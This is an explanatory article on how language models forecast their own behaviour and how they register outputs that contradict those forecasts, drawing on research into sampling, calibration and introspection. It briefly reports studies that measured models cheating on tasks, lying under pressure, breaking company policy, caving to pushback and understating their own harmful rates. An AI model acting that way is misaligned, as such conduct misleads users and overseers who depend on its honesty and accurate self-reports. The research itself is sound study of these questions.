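# How an AI should revise its self-model after acting against its own prediction

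## Self-predictions, sampled words and how the two can disagree

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. When people ask a chatbot about its own behaviour, such as how it would answer a question or whether it would delete a file without permission, the reply is in effect a forecast. The model can then produce a different output from the one it forecast.

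How an AI system should respond to a failed self-prediction depends on why it failed. If the prediction rested on a false belief about how the system behaves, the belief should change. The belief may instead have been accurate and the output merely unlikely, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If the belief describes how the system ought to behave, the behaviour needs correcting. Philosophers and logicians have developed theories of how a believer should replace one belief with another, and machine-learning researchers have measured several of the abilities that revising a self-model requires. No published experiment appears to cover the whole sequence from prediction to failure to revision, so the evidence comes from studies of its parts.

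Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, A and B. It predicts that it will choose A 98% of the time, then outputs B. Whether the prediction was wrong depends partly on how the model chooses each word.

### How a model draws a word

A model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model takes in the text so far, its context, and computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

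$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the model. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add to one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer-support system can look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. They treat each action as one token and give the four actions scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are about 12.2, 3.9, 2.7 and 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of roughly 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

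The model's computation ends with a probability for every token, and a separate step, sampling, picks one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a single token settles the choice between A and B, and A has probability 0.98. A then covers the line from 0 to 0.98, and B covers the rest. The computer generates a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.41, the output is A, and if it is 0.991, the output is B. The number comes from a deterministic routine that imitates chance, so restarting the routine from the same seed, with everything else unchanged, gives the same output again. If that output is B, it is added to the context, and the model generates every later token as a continuation of a text in which the answer was B.

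Temperature changes the sizes of the stretches before the dart flies. Dividing all the scores by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is one again. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so B's 0.02 becomes 0.0004 and A's 0.98 becomes 0.9604. After rescaling, B has a chance of about 0.04%. At 1.5 the power is two-thirds, the two numbers become 0.074 and 0.987, and B has a chance of about 7%. B is therefore more than 150 times as likely at the higher setting, although nothing inside the model has changed. (These figures assume only two options. In Hydari and Iqbal's four-way case, the denial that has about 2% at a temperature of 1 has about 0.1% at 0.5.)

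Two other settings can remove B entirely. A temperature of 0 conventionally means greedy decoding, in which the system takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together reach some threshold, often 0.9 to 0.95, and discards the rest before the draw. Aboulalaâ describes it as the default in deployed chat systems, usually applied after temperature. With a threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 1, A passes the threshold alone, so B can never appear. At a temperature of 1.5, A falls to 93%, below the threshold, so B stays in the group with its 7%. A forecast of "A 98% of the time" therefore depends on the settings as well as the model, and a model without information about its settings has to guess part of the answer.

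Two quantities describe how unusual a draw was. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and B at 2% carries about 5.6 bits of surprise while A at 98% carries 0.03. Entropy is the average surprise to be expected before the draw, with each token's surprise weighted by its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

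The entropy of the choice between A and B is about 0.14 bits, so B, with 5.6 bits of surprise, is about forty times as surprising as the average draw. If fifty different words could come next in a story, each with a 2% chance, whichever word appears also has 5.6 bits of surprise. But the entropy there is 5.6 bits too, so nothing odd has happened. A low probability is notable only when the model was close to certain of something else. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a study of how models react to their own text, also uses surprise and entropy.

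### Probabilities, forecasts and self-descriptions

People use the word "prediction" for three different things: the probabilities just described, a forecast the model puts into words, and the model's general account of what it is like. Each can disagree with the output in a different way.

At a temperature of 1 and with no tokens excluded, sampling draws each token with the probability the model assigned it. It can therefore produce B even when A was more likely, just as a loaded die sometimes lands on one of its rarer faces, and this doesn't mean the probabilities were wrong. Here, "the model predicted A" means only that A had the highest probability.

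A self-prediction is a forecast in words, such as "I will choose A" or "I will choose A 98% of the time". The model samples it token by token, like any other text, so a second run might give 95% or 99.9%. The stated number need not match the probabilities that will later govern the choice. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared worded answers with underlying probabilities in 21 open models. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recorded which sentence each model gave the higher probability. Then they asked the model in words which was acceptable. Most models did well by either method, but the two sets of answers agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model's worded answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those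 of a nearly identical model trained from a different random start. The models date from around 2024 and the test concerned grammar and word choice, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current system forecasts its own decisions, but it does show that probabilities and worded answers need to be measured separately.

There is a further gap between a token and an option. A model can give answer A by writing "A", by writing "Option A", or by reasoning for three paragraphs and ending there. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which concerns training models to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt, handles this with an outcome distribution. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that amount to it:

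$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

In this formula $y$ is a complete response, $P(y)$ is its probability, and $\varphi(y)$ is the outcome that a reader or a parsing program extracts from it. The forecast "A 98% of the time" is a claim about $\pi(A)$. Nobody can list every possible response, so researchers estimate the sum by resampling, running the same prompt many times and counting the outcomes. The formula also shows why the last token's probability can mislead. Suppose the model reasons before answering and an unlikely word early on sends the reasoning towards B. Given everything written before the answer, B may then have a probability close to 100%, so the final token carries almost no surprise even though B was unlikely given the prompt alone.

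The self-model is broader than any single prediction. It is what the system believes, or would report, about how it behaves, for example that it is cautious with other people's files or that it sticks to correct answers when a user objects. A single output seldom directly contradicts such a description, because someone first has to work out what the description implies for that case. But a mismatch can be clear over many outputs. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.3-70B, which put its rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure at 0% for every academic subject, while its measured rate varied by subject. Across the paper's nine evaluations, such descriptions barely tracked behaviour.

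In the running example, the system's self-model might be that it strongly prefers A in situations of this kind, so it predicts that it will choose A 98% of the time. The actual probabilities at the moment of choice may be 98 to 2 or 60 to 40, and the output B is compatible with both. If they were 98 to 2, the self-model was correct and B was an unlikely draw. If they were 60 to 40, the self-prediction was badly off and B was an ordinary result.

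### What a rare output contradicts

If the model had predicted "I will choose A," then choosing B would have proved it wrong. But a single B is consistent with the prediction "I will choose A 98% of the time," which implies a 2% chance of B. That B may still count as evidence against the 98% rate, because it would have been more likely if the true rate were 60%, and how much it should count is something to calculate.

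A flat forecast such as "I will choose A" is often shorthand for "I will very probably choose A", but it leaves out the probability, which anyone, including the model, needs in order to tell an expected failure from an informative one. A model that chooses A 98% of the time and always forecasts A flatly will be wrong in about two cases out of a hundred, even if its beliefs about its tendencies are accurate. If it treated each of those cases as a discovery about itself, it would replace an accurate belief with a worse one.

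Over many draws, rare outputs are to be expected. If a model faces fifty separate choices like the one between A and B, and the true rate of A is 98%, it has about a 64% chance of outputting B at least once. Ordinary text involves far more draws. If each token in a text of 1,000 has a 1% chance of being a rare one, the text should contain about ten, give or take three, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 23,000. Aboulalaâ makes a related calculation for the long tail of implausible tokens, which together often hold a few per cent of the probability. With 3% in the tail, a text of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain at least one implausible token. One such token can spoil everything after it, so deployed systems discard the tail before drawing.

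### When the draw is not the cause

So far, B has come from random sampling. Outputs also vary for other reasons, so a model that attributes every odd output to sampling will sometimes be wrong.

Some of the variation comes from arithmetic. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which a processor adds a list of numbers can change the last digits of the sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes, the same prompt can therefore produce different tokens alone and in a batch, even at a temperature of 0. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, from two runs of the same question with greedy decoding. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65%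 and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. They also compared twelve set-ups that varied in the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size. Across these, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Engineers can suppress the batch effect, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows one widely used type of server software by about 34% on average.

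Rounding is nonetheless a poor explanation for B at the moment of choice. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities change when other prompts share the processor. The shifts were substantial for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1, so an option at 2% stays close to 2%. Rounding could still produce B indirectly, if it changed which of two nearly tied tokens was chosen earlier in the text and the new wording then made B likely.

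Infrastructure bugs can also degrade a model's output, as three did to Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). One was a server misconfiguration that caused errors during token generation, and another was a compiler bug in the step that picks out the most likely tokens. A model that had revised its self-model because of those outputs would have mistaken infrastructure faults for facts about itself. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists another source of drift: providers update models without changing their names. A forecast that was accurate for the old model can then be tested against a different one.

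The context may also have changed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a system which retrieves documents, keeps a memory or calls tools rarely receives exactly the same input twice, even when the user's request looks the same. A forecast of 98% for one context may therefore be wrong for another. Stating the forecast also changes the context. A model that has just written "I will choose A 98% of the time" has that sentence in its input when it chooses, which can raise or lower the chance of A. Anyone who checks the 98% by resampling must decide whether to keep the forecast in the prompt, because the two versions may give different rates.

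## Stating a self-prediction that can be tested

An AI can use a failed prediction to correct its self-model only if the prediction was specific enough to test. Almost any behavior is consistent with "I tend to be careful", whereas "I will choose A 98% of the time" can be tested, but only after someone decides what counts as A, which prompt and temperature the prediction covers, and whether the prediction stays in the prompt while the model chooses. Researchers who test self-prediction have made these decisions differently, which is part of the reason they disagree about how well models know themselves.

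### Choosing what to ask, and when

A flat forecast, such as "I will do A", is the easiest kind to check because it takes only one output. It suits behaviour that hardly varies but works badly when behaviour is mixed. If the AI does A 60% of the time, a flat forecast of A is wrong 40% of the time. A forecast can instead state the 60% rate, but checking it takes many samples.

Asking for a rate also makes it easy to confuse forecasting a frequency with aiming for one. Models are poor at hitting a frequency on purpose. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes tests in which a prompt asked for the answer "1" with a stated probability. As that probability rose, every tested model's answers jumped from nearly all of one kind to nearly all of the other, when they should have shifted gradually. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a related case in which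 a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time repeats the figure correctly but samples a result from probabilities that don't match it.

Predicting a whole reply word for word is rarely useful, since two samples of a long reply almost never match. A model asked "What would you output, given this prompt?" can also ignore the first half of the question and simply answer the prompt. To prevent this, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked about a feature of the output, such as its second character, whether a number would be even or odd, or whether a business decision would favour wealth. The feature has to be one that a program or a strict rule can check. For example, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used a program that parses code to check whether it calls certain functions. However, a feature is easier to predict correctly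 by luck. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, it can be right 80% of the time by always predicting "even", without considering the sequence.

Before it acts, a model can base a prediction only on the prompt and its beliefs. Afterwards it can read the output in the transcript, so a question asked then has to concern something that has not happened. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed a model its own transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A model that has just output B unexpectedly could use a question like this to look for the cause. The answer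 can't show what the model would have forecast beforehand, because the model may draw on the output it can now see.

The last choice is whether to ask for the forecast and measure the behaviour in the same conversation, where the forecast can affect the behaviour. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports a comparable effect in GPT-4o, whose stated attitudes shifted after it wrote in favour of a position, and shifted more when the prompt presented the position as the model's own choice. Binder and colleagues avoided the problem by using separate conversations. But an agent that forecasts and then acts usually does both in one conversation, so testers should also measure the rate of the behaviour with the forecast left in the context.

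With these choices made, the running example becomes something like "Given this prompt, at temperature 1 and with this forecast hidden from me, 98% of my replies will end in A."

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which meteorologists first used for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast $r$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 98% for A scores 0.0004 when A appears and 0.9604 when B does. If the true rate of A is $p$, the average score over many draws is

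$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The term $(r-p)^2$ is the error in the forecast. The term $p(1-p)$ comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The total is lowest when $r$ equals $p$, so a model that knows its true rate gains nothing by stating a different one. If the true rate of A is 60%, a forecast of 98% has an average score of 0.384, while a forecast of 60% has an average score of 0.24.

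The Brier score barely penalizes overconfidence near certainty. If the true rate of A is 98%, a forecast of 98% has an average score of 0.0196, and "always A", treated as a forecast of 100%, has an average of 0.0200. Anyone who cares about rare failures may prefer the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A single B scores 5.6 bits after a forecast of 98% for A, and infinitely many after a forecast of 100%.

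Researchers who sample a prompt repeatedly can compare the forecast $r$ with a measured rate $g$ instead of a single outcome. Zeng and colleagues score the forecast as $1-(r-g)^2$, so higher is better. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.7 had to complete a Python function that finds how deeply parentheses are nested. They asked it for the probability that its code would call any of a list of built-in functions. The model answered 0.92, reasoning that "max" was the idiomatic way to track the greatest depth. Only one of five samples used a listed function. The other four updated the maximum by hand with a comparison, which the model had mentioned but treated as rare. Five samples are too few to show that the true rate is 20%, since a rate of 50% would produce one or none about 19% of the time. But they are enough to rule out 92%, which would produce one or none about once in 5,000 tries.

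That forecast scores about 0.48, which is much worse than half marks, because answering 50% to every question guarantees at least 0.75. Raw scores therefore need a baseline, and Zeng and colleagues define skill as the raw score minus the score of a dummy predictor. The dummy always gives the most common outcome for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and the average rate for numerical ones. Suppose edits to the prompt change a model's answer in 5% of cases. The dummy always predicts "no change" and scores 0.95. A model that scores 0.93 has a skill of −0.02, and a perfect one has a skill of 0.05.

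The dummy is harder to beat than its name suggests, because the researchers compute its constant answer from measurements of the model's behaviour that the model has not seen. Skill can in theory range from −1 to 1, but a model can reach 1 only on a task where the dummy scores zero.

### How good the forecasts are

Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models on nine tasks, using questions from mathematics, coding, safety and social-bias test sets. In some tasks, the model had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, how often it would, or which of three edits would change it most. In others, it had to identify which part of a prompt mattered most, estimate how likely its answer was to be correct, report the confidence it had stated earlier, predict how often a feature would appear, or predict its full output. In the remaining task, it had to write an edit that would change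 its own behaviour.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, 0.147, while the small Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.007, no better than the dummy. Six leading models had raw scores averaging about 0.81 on five of the tasks, but most of that figure reflects regularities that a constant answer also captures. Even 0.147 may overstate the models' skill, because two of the nine tasks, predicting the full output and writing an edit, have a baseline of zero. Zeng and colleagues note that these two tasks contribute much of the average among the open models they examined. More capable models did not consistently do better.

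In the 18-model comparison, the researchers saved money by taking one sample per prompt, nominally at a temperature of 0, and used that single output to estimate each rate. This limits how well the comparison can score predicted rates, since a model that correctly forecast 60% would lose points on every such question through chance alone. However, when they varied the temperature and the number of samples for Llama-3.1-8B, its average skill barely changed.

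One arithmetic problem shows how a model's forecast can fail even when it understands the question. Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the task is to add their weights. The answer is 623. The researchers then added the note "In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb," although the problem implies 498. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 whether the note would change their answers, and all three said no because they would trust the stated relationship. In ten trials each, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 nine times, Gemini ten times and Claude three times. Claude's "no" counted as correct, but a predicted switching rate of 30% would have been more informative.

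Blandfort and Pawar found the same pattern on a larger scale. Across many situations, they measured how often 12 models did things such as giving way to pushback in different academic subjects, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure or breaking a company's policy. They then compared 15 ways of forecasting those rates. Their main measure was the correlation between forecast and measured rates, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they are unrelated. Forecasts can score well by identifying which situations make a behaviour more likely, even if they get the overall level wrong. The researchers chose the settings on one part of the data and scored the forecasts once on another, to avoid tuning their methods to the answers.

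| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
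| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, with no question asked | 0.53 |

Giving a model more information improved its predictions, but asking it specifically about itself did not. When a model could see the exact test questions, its answers about itself correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves.

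The researchers also estimated how much of the variation was particular to each model, because that result would be unremarkable if all assistants behaved alike. The share was about 4% for accuracy in academic subjects, since models mostly find the same subjects hard, but as high as 97% for the two evaluations of policy-breaking by agents. Those two evaluations therefore left plenty of model-specific behaviour to predict, yet forecasts from a description reached correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08. Some of the forecasting failures there may come from the difficulty of foreseeing a long interaction, since even the forecasts made with test questions were based on only the opening of each agent task. After the researchers allowed for what other models' behaviour already predicted, forecasts from the exact questions still added a small amount, a partial correlation of 0.12.

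The one consistent effect of first-person questions was that, for behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. If a model predicts that it will almost never do something harmful and then does it, it should consider this bias before attributing the error to chance. Larger models were not clearly better at self-report, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

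### Comparing self-prediction with prediction by another model

If a model knows something about itself that others can't easily learn, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model does. Binder and colleagues tested this idea with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded each model's answers to a range of prompts, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on roughly 30,000 questions about features of those answers. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Before this training, they did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After it, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

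The researchers also trained each model on the same number of facts about a different model. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, the result is hard to attribute to one model being better at the task. Even with more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, was less than one percentage point more accurate at predicting itself than other models were at predicting it.

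The trained models had also learned something about how often they would give different answers, although their training data contained only single answers produced at temperature 0. The researchers sampled each prompt 20 times at temperature 1 and compared the spread of answers with the spread of forecasts. On one task, in which Llama predicted the second character of an animal's name, the average gap between forecast and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o made the forecasts about Llama, the gap fell only to 21.3. Results for Llama on other features were weaker.

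The experiment closest to revising a self-model started with the GPT-4o model that could predict its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data contained no forecasts. On prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Some of its self-predictions had changed along with its behaviour without anyone pointing out a failure. But the change came through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A single surprising output in a conversation doesn't change the weights, so it can't correct the self-model this way.

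The abilities were also narrow. The models failed to predict features that depend on long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They couldn't detect their own bias towards particular opinions. The training also didn't consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate with each other.

Song and colleagues argued that the comparison was flawed because a model resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model, so its answers might fit its own behaviour best for that reason alone. They allowed for this when they compared models' worded answers with their probabilities. Across every pairing of their 21 models, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to itself would predict. They found the same result with a simpler task, in which a model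 had to pick the better of two words to continue a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random strings of words with no correct answer, so shared knowledge of the right answer could not hide a model's knowledge of itself.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning and asked about grammar and word choice, not about what the model would do. But their objection to *Looking Inward* still applies, because GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways that training on the same facts may not remove.

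Later attempts have had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits, using data about itself and data about the other for each model. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction in their training experiments, where Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. These models are much smaller than Llama 70B, and GPT-3.5 showed almost no advantage in the original experiment, so the advantage may appear only in more capable models.

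*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports a self-prediction advantage without any fine-tuning. The tasks included predicting a particular word of the model's own next reply, and predicting, without reasoning, how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Across the tasks, models tended to predict their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. However, this is a weaker test than either of the earlier ones, because the other models had received no examples of the target's behaviour and the comparison did not account for similarity between models. On the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were, so it was doing more than reporting its first reaction.

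### Inner access or general knowledge

The disagreement is about what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which you know you feel without watching what you do. A language model would have privileged access if its reports about itself depended on internal states that an observer with the same text could not work out. Accurate reports alone don't establish this. For instance, a model can often name its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence, but a different model can name it just as accurately from the text alone. If the prompt asks for a "crazy" sentence, the first model also tends to report a high temperature, whatever the real one is.

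In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a representation of the model's own state as a state, such as "my answer was a guess". Binder and colleagues suggest that their models predict themselves by self-simulation. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model would internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". Singh and colleagues accept that this would involve privileged access, since another model would simulate a different answer, but they argue that it would still be ordinary processing, which nothing in the model monitors. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the conflicting results similarly. It says that models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has access to its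 own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show they are aware of how they work.

Self-simulation would also help explain why *Looking Inward* and *Strangers to Themselves* reached such different results. A model can simulate its answer to one short prompt, but not a rate across hundreds of situations, because, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, no single run of the model contains that rate. To answer a question like "How often do you give in to pressure?", the model may have only general knowledge of AI assistants to draw on. On this view, a model should trust "I will choose A here" more than "I usually choose A in cases like this" if the choice is short and needs little reasoning.

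The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from tests of models' explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain it. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. Seeing the explanation removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model being predicted. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had reached the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation carries information about that model, though perhaps only because the explanation and the decision rely on the same concepts.

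The same study found that some explanations were misleading. GPT-5.2 chose to continue in a dilemma where a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

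*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that behavioural accuracy alone often won't settle the question. A system can revise its self-model without settling it, but it does need to know how far to trust a forecast, which depends on where the forecast came from. If "A 98% of the time" summarises several hundred recorded runs of similar prompts, a single B should barely change the estimate. If the model produced the figure on the spot, it deserves about as much trust as Claude's 92%, and a few contrary samples should be enough to overturn it. The record doesn't have to be private to the model. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own measured rates, its forecasts improved, but an outside model given the same rates did better still.

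## Noticing that an output was not the one predicted

After B appears, the system can revise its self-model only if it registers that B was not what it predicted. Experiments have found two ways this happens. A model that reads back an unlikely token automatically becomes less certain about what comes next. And when someone asks a model whether it meant to say B, it can compare B with what it had been about to say. The two seem to rely on different internal processes, and neither reveals why B appeared.

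Sampling happens outside the model, so the model receives the result only as input. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that a model's internal state depends only on its fixed parameters and the tokens it has processed so far. If the rest of the text is the same, an answer of B that had a 2% chance of being sampled therefore leaves the model in the same state as a B that a researcher typed into its reply. The model can't detect the sampling, only, at most, that B was improbable. Researchers therefore don't have to wait for rare outputs to see how a model reacts to them. They can insert the text into the model's own turn, which they call prefilling.

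### The automatic reaction to an unlikely word

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey studied the automatic reaction, mostly in Llama-3.1-70B. The median entropy of the model's next-token probabilities was about 0.03 bits on chat replies it had written itself, meaning it usually gave nearly all the probability to one token, and 2.5 bits on web pages. Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so the researchers also ran a fairer comparison, in which five chat models answered the same 20 questions and each model then read all five sets of answers. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. If the cause had been that one model wrote more predictable prose, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

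The effect depends on model size and training. It was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.6 bits at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, did not show the effect. In another model, OLMo-3, the effect first appeared after training on example replies, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Further training on people's preferences between replies extended it to text outside that turn.

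Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but greater certainty doesn't by itself show that a model represents a text as its own. A model's own text consists mostly of words it found likely, so it finds more of the words in another model's text unlikely. If each unlikely word makes the model less certain about the next one, that alone could explain at least part of the gap in certainty.

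To test this, the researchers kept a text fixed and changed only its last token. They recorded the model's probabilities for the next token, appended a token of a chosen rank, and measured the entropy one step later. In one example the most likely token was "were", with "lived" somewhat less likely and "built" less likely still, though plausible. They tried twenty ranks in each context and found that the results fell roughly on a line:

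$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

Here $H$ is the entropy before the token, which is also the expected surprise, and $S$ is the surprise of the token that the researchers appended. $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy from that step to the next, so the left side is the proportional change in the model's uncertainty. The fraction on the right is the token's excess surprise relative to the expected surprise. The slope $a$ is the strength of the reaction, and $\beta$ is the change that follows a token exactly as surprising as expected.

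Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is −0.3. A token with the expected surprise would lower the model's entropy by 30%, while a token with three times the expected surprise would raise it by 10%. If $\beta$ were zero, the first token would not change the entropy and the second would raise it by 40%.

By this measure, any of the fifty equally likely words in the earlier story example has an excess surprise of zero. B also has a 2% chance, but its relative excess surprise is about 39, compared with −0.8 for A. The straight-line relationship may not hold at values as high as 39.

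The slope was similar in all three conditions: the chat model at the start of a reply, the same model reading web text, and the base model reading web text. So the reaction to surprise exists before a model learns to be an assistant. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in chat, where the model became more certain even after a token of ordinary surprise. But the researchers took all the chat measurements at the first word of a reply. That word often determines much of what follows, so part of the drop in uncertainty may come from its position.

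Another problem with reading the line as cause and effect is that some words leave more possibilities open than others, however likely they were. The researchers therefore looked for internal activity that tracks surprise and altered it directly. They sorted the model's internal states by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged the states within each group. Then they moved the model's state partway towards one of these averages while leaving the text unchanged. Moving it towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and moving it towards low surprise lowered it.

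The same procedure had almost no effect with states sorted by entropy. Pushing the model across a range of 1.3 bits changed its actual entropy by less than 0.1 bits. Llama's internal states therefore contain a readable trace of its uncertainty, but this trace hardly affects its next prediction, whereas the trace of surprise does. Finding a signal inside a model is not enough to show that the model uses it.

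Another of their experiments comes closer to a failed self-prediction, because it concerns what a reply will be about. When asked 50 times to "Think of a food", Llama's chat version chose the same few foods far more consistently than the base version did, so it had in effect settled on a topic before its first word. The researchers then started its reply with "Haggis is", either after a request to describe haggis or after the open request. The text that followed had higher entropy after the open request, where haggis conflicted with the food the model would probably have chosen. The result was the same for all eight subjects they tried, including sports and philosophers. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the inserted words narrowed the topic when it had not already settled on one.

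If B works in the same way, it makes the next few words somewhat more random, which slightly raises the chance of another odd one. This rise in entropy is not a belief, so it is far from a revised self-model. These experiments didn't test whether it ever leads a model to stop and remark on what it has written.

### The comparison a model makes when asked

To study explicit reports, Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. Llama had to answer a question, examine its answer, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". A model stores intermediate results for every token it reads and uses them to produce later tokens. To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers used patching, which replaces these stored results with ones computed from a different text.

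The researchers patched in both directions. In the first direction, Llama freely chose a food, wrote about it and correctly reported that its reply had not been prefilled. The researchers then replaced the stored results for the question "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". The reply no longer matched what the model had stored, and Llama now reported that it had been prefilled, although the model had written every word. This worked in all eight subjects, but in three of them it failed when the patch began at the first token of the reply.

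In the second direction, they started the reply to "Think of a food" with text about haggis, which Llama correctly flagged as prefilled. They then replaced the stored results for the open question with those for "Describe haggis", which matched the inserted text. They tried this in the five subjects where Llama reliably detected short insertions. Before the patch, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 56% and 99%. Afterwards, the probability was 16% for chemical elements and below 1% for the other four subjects.

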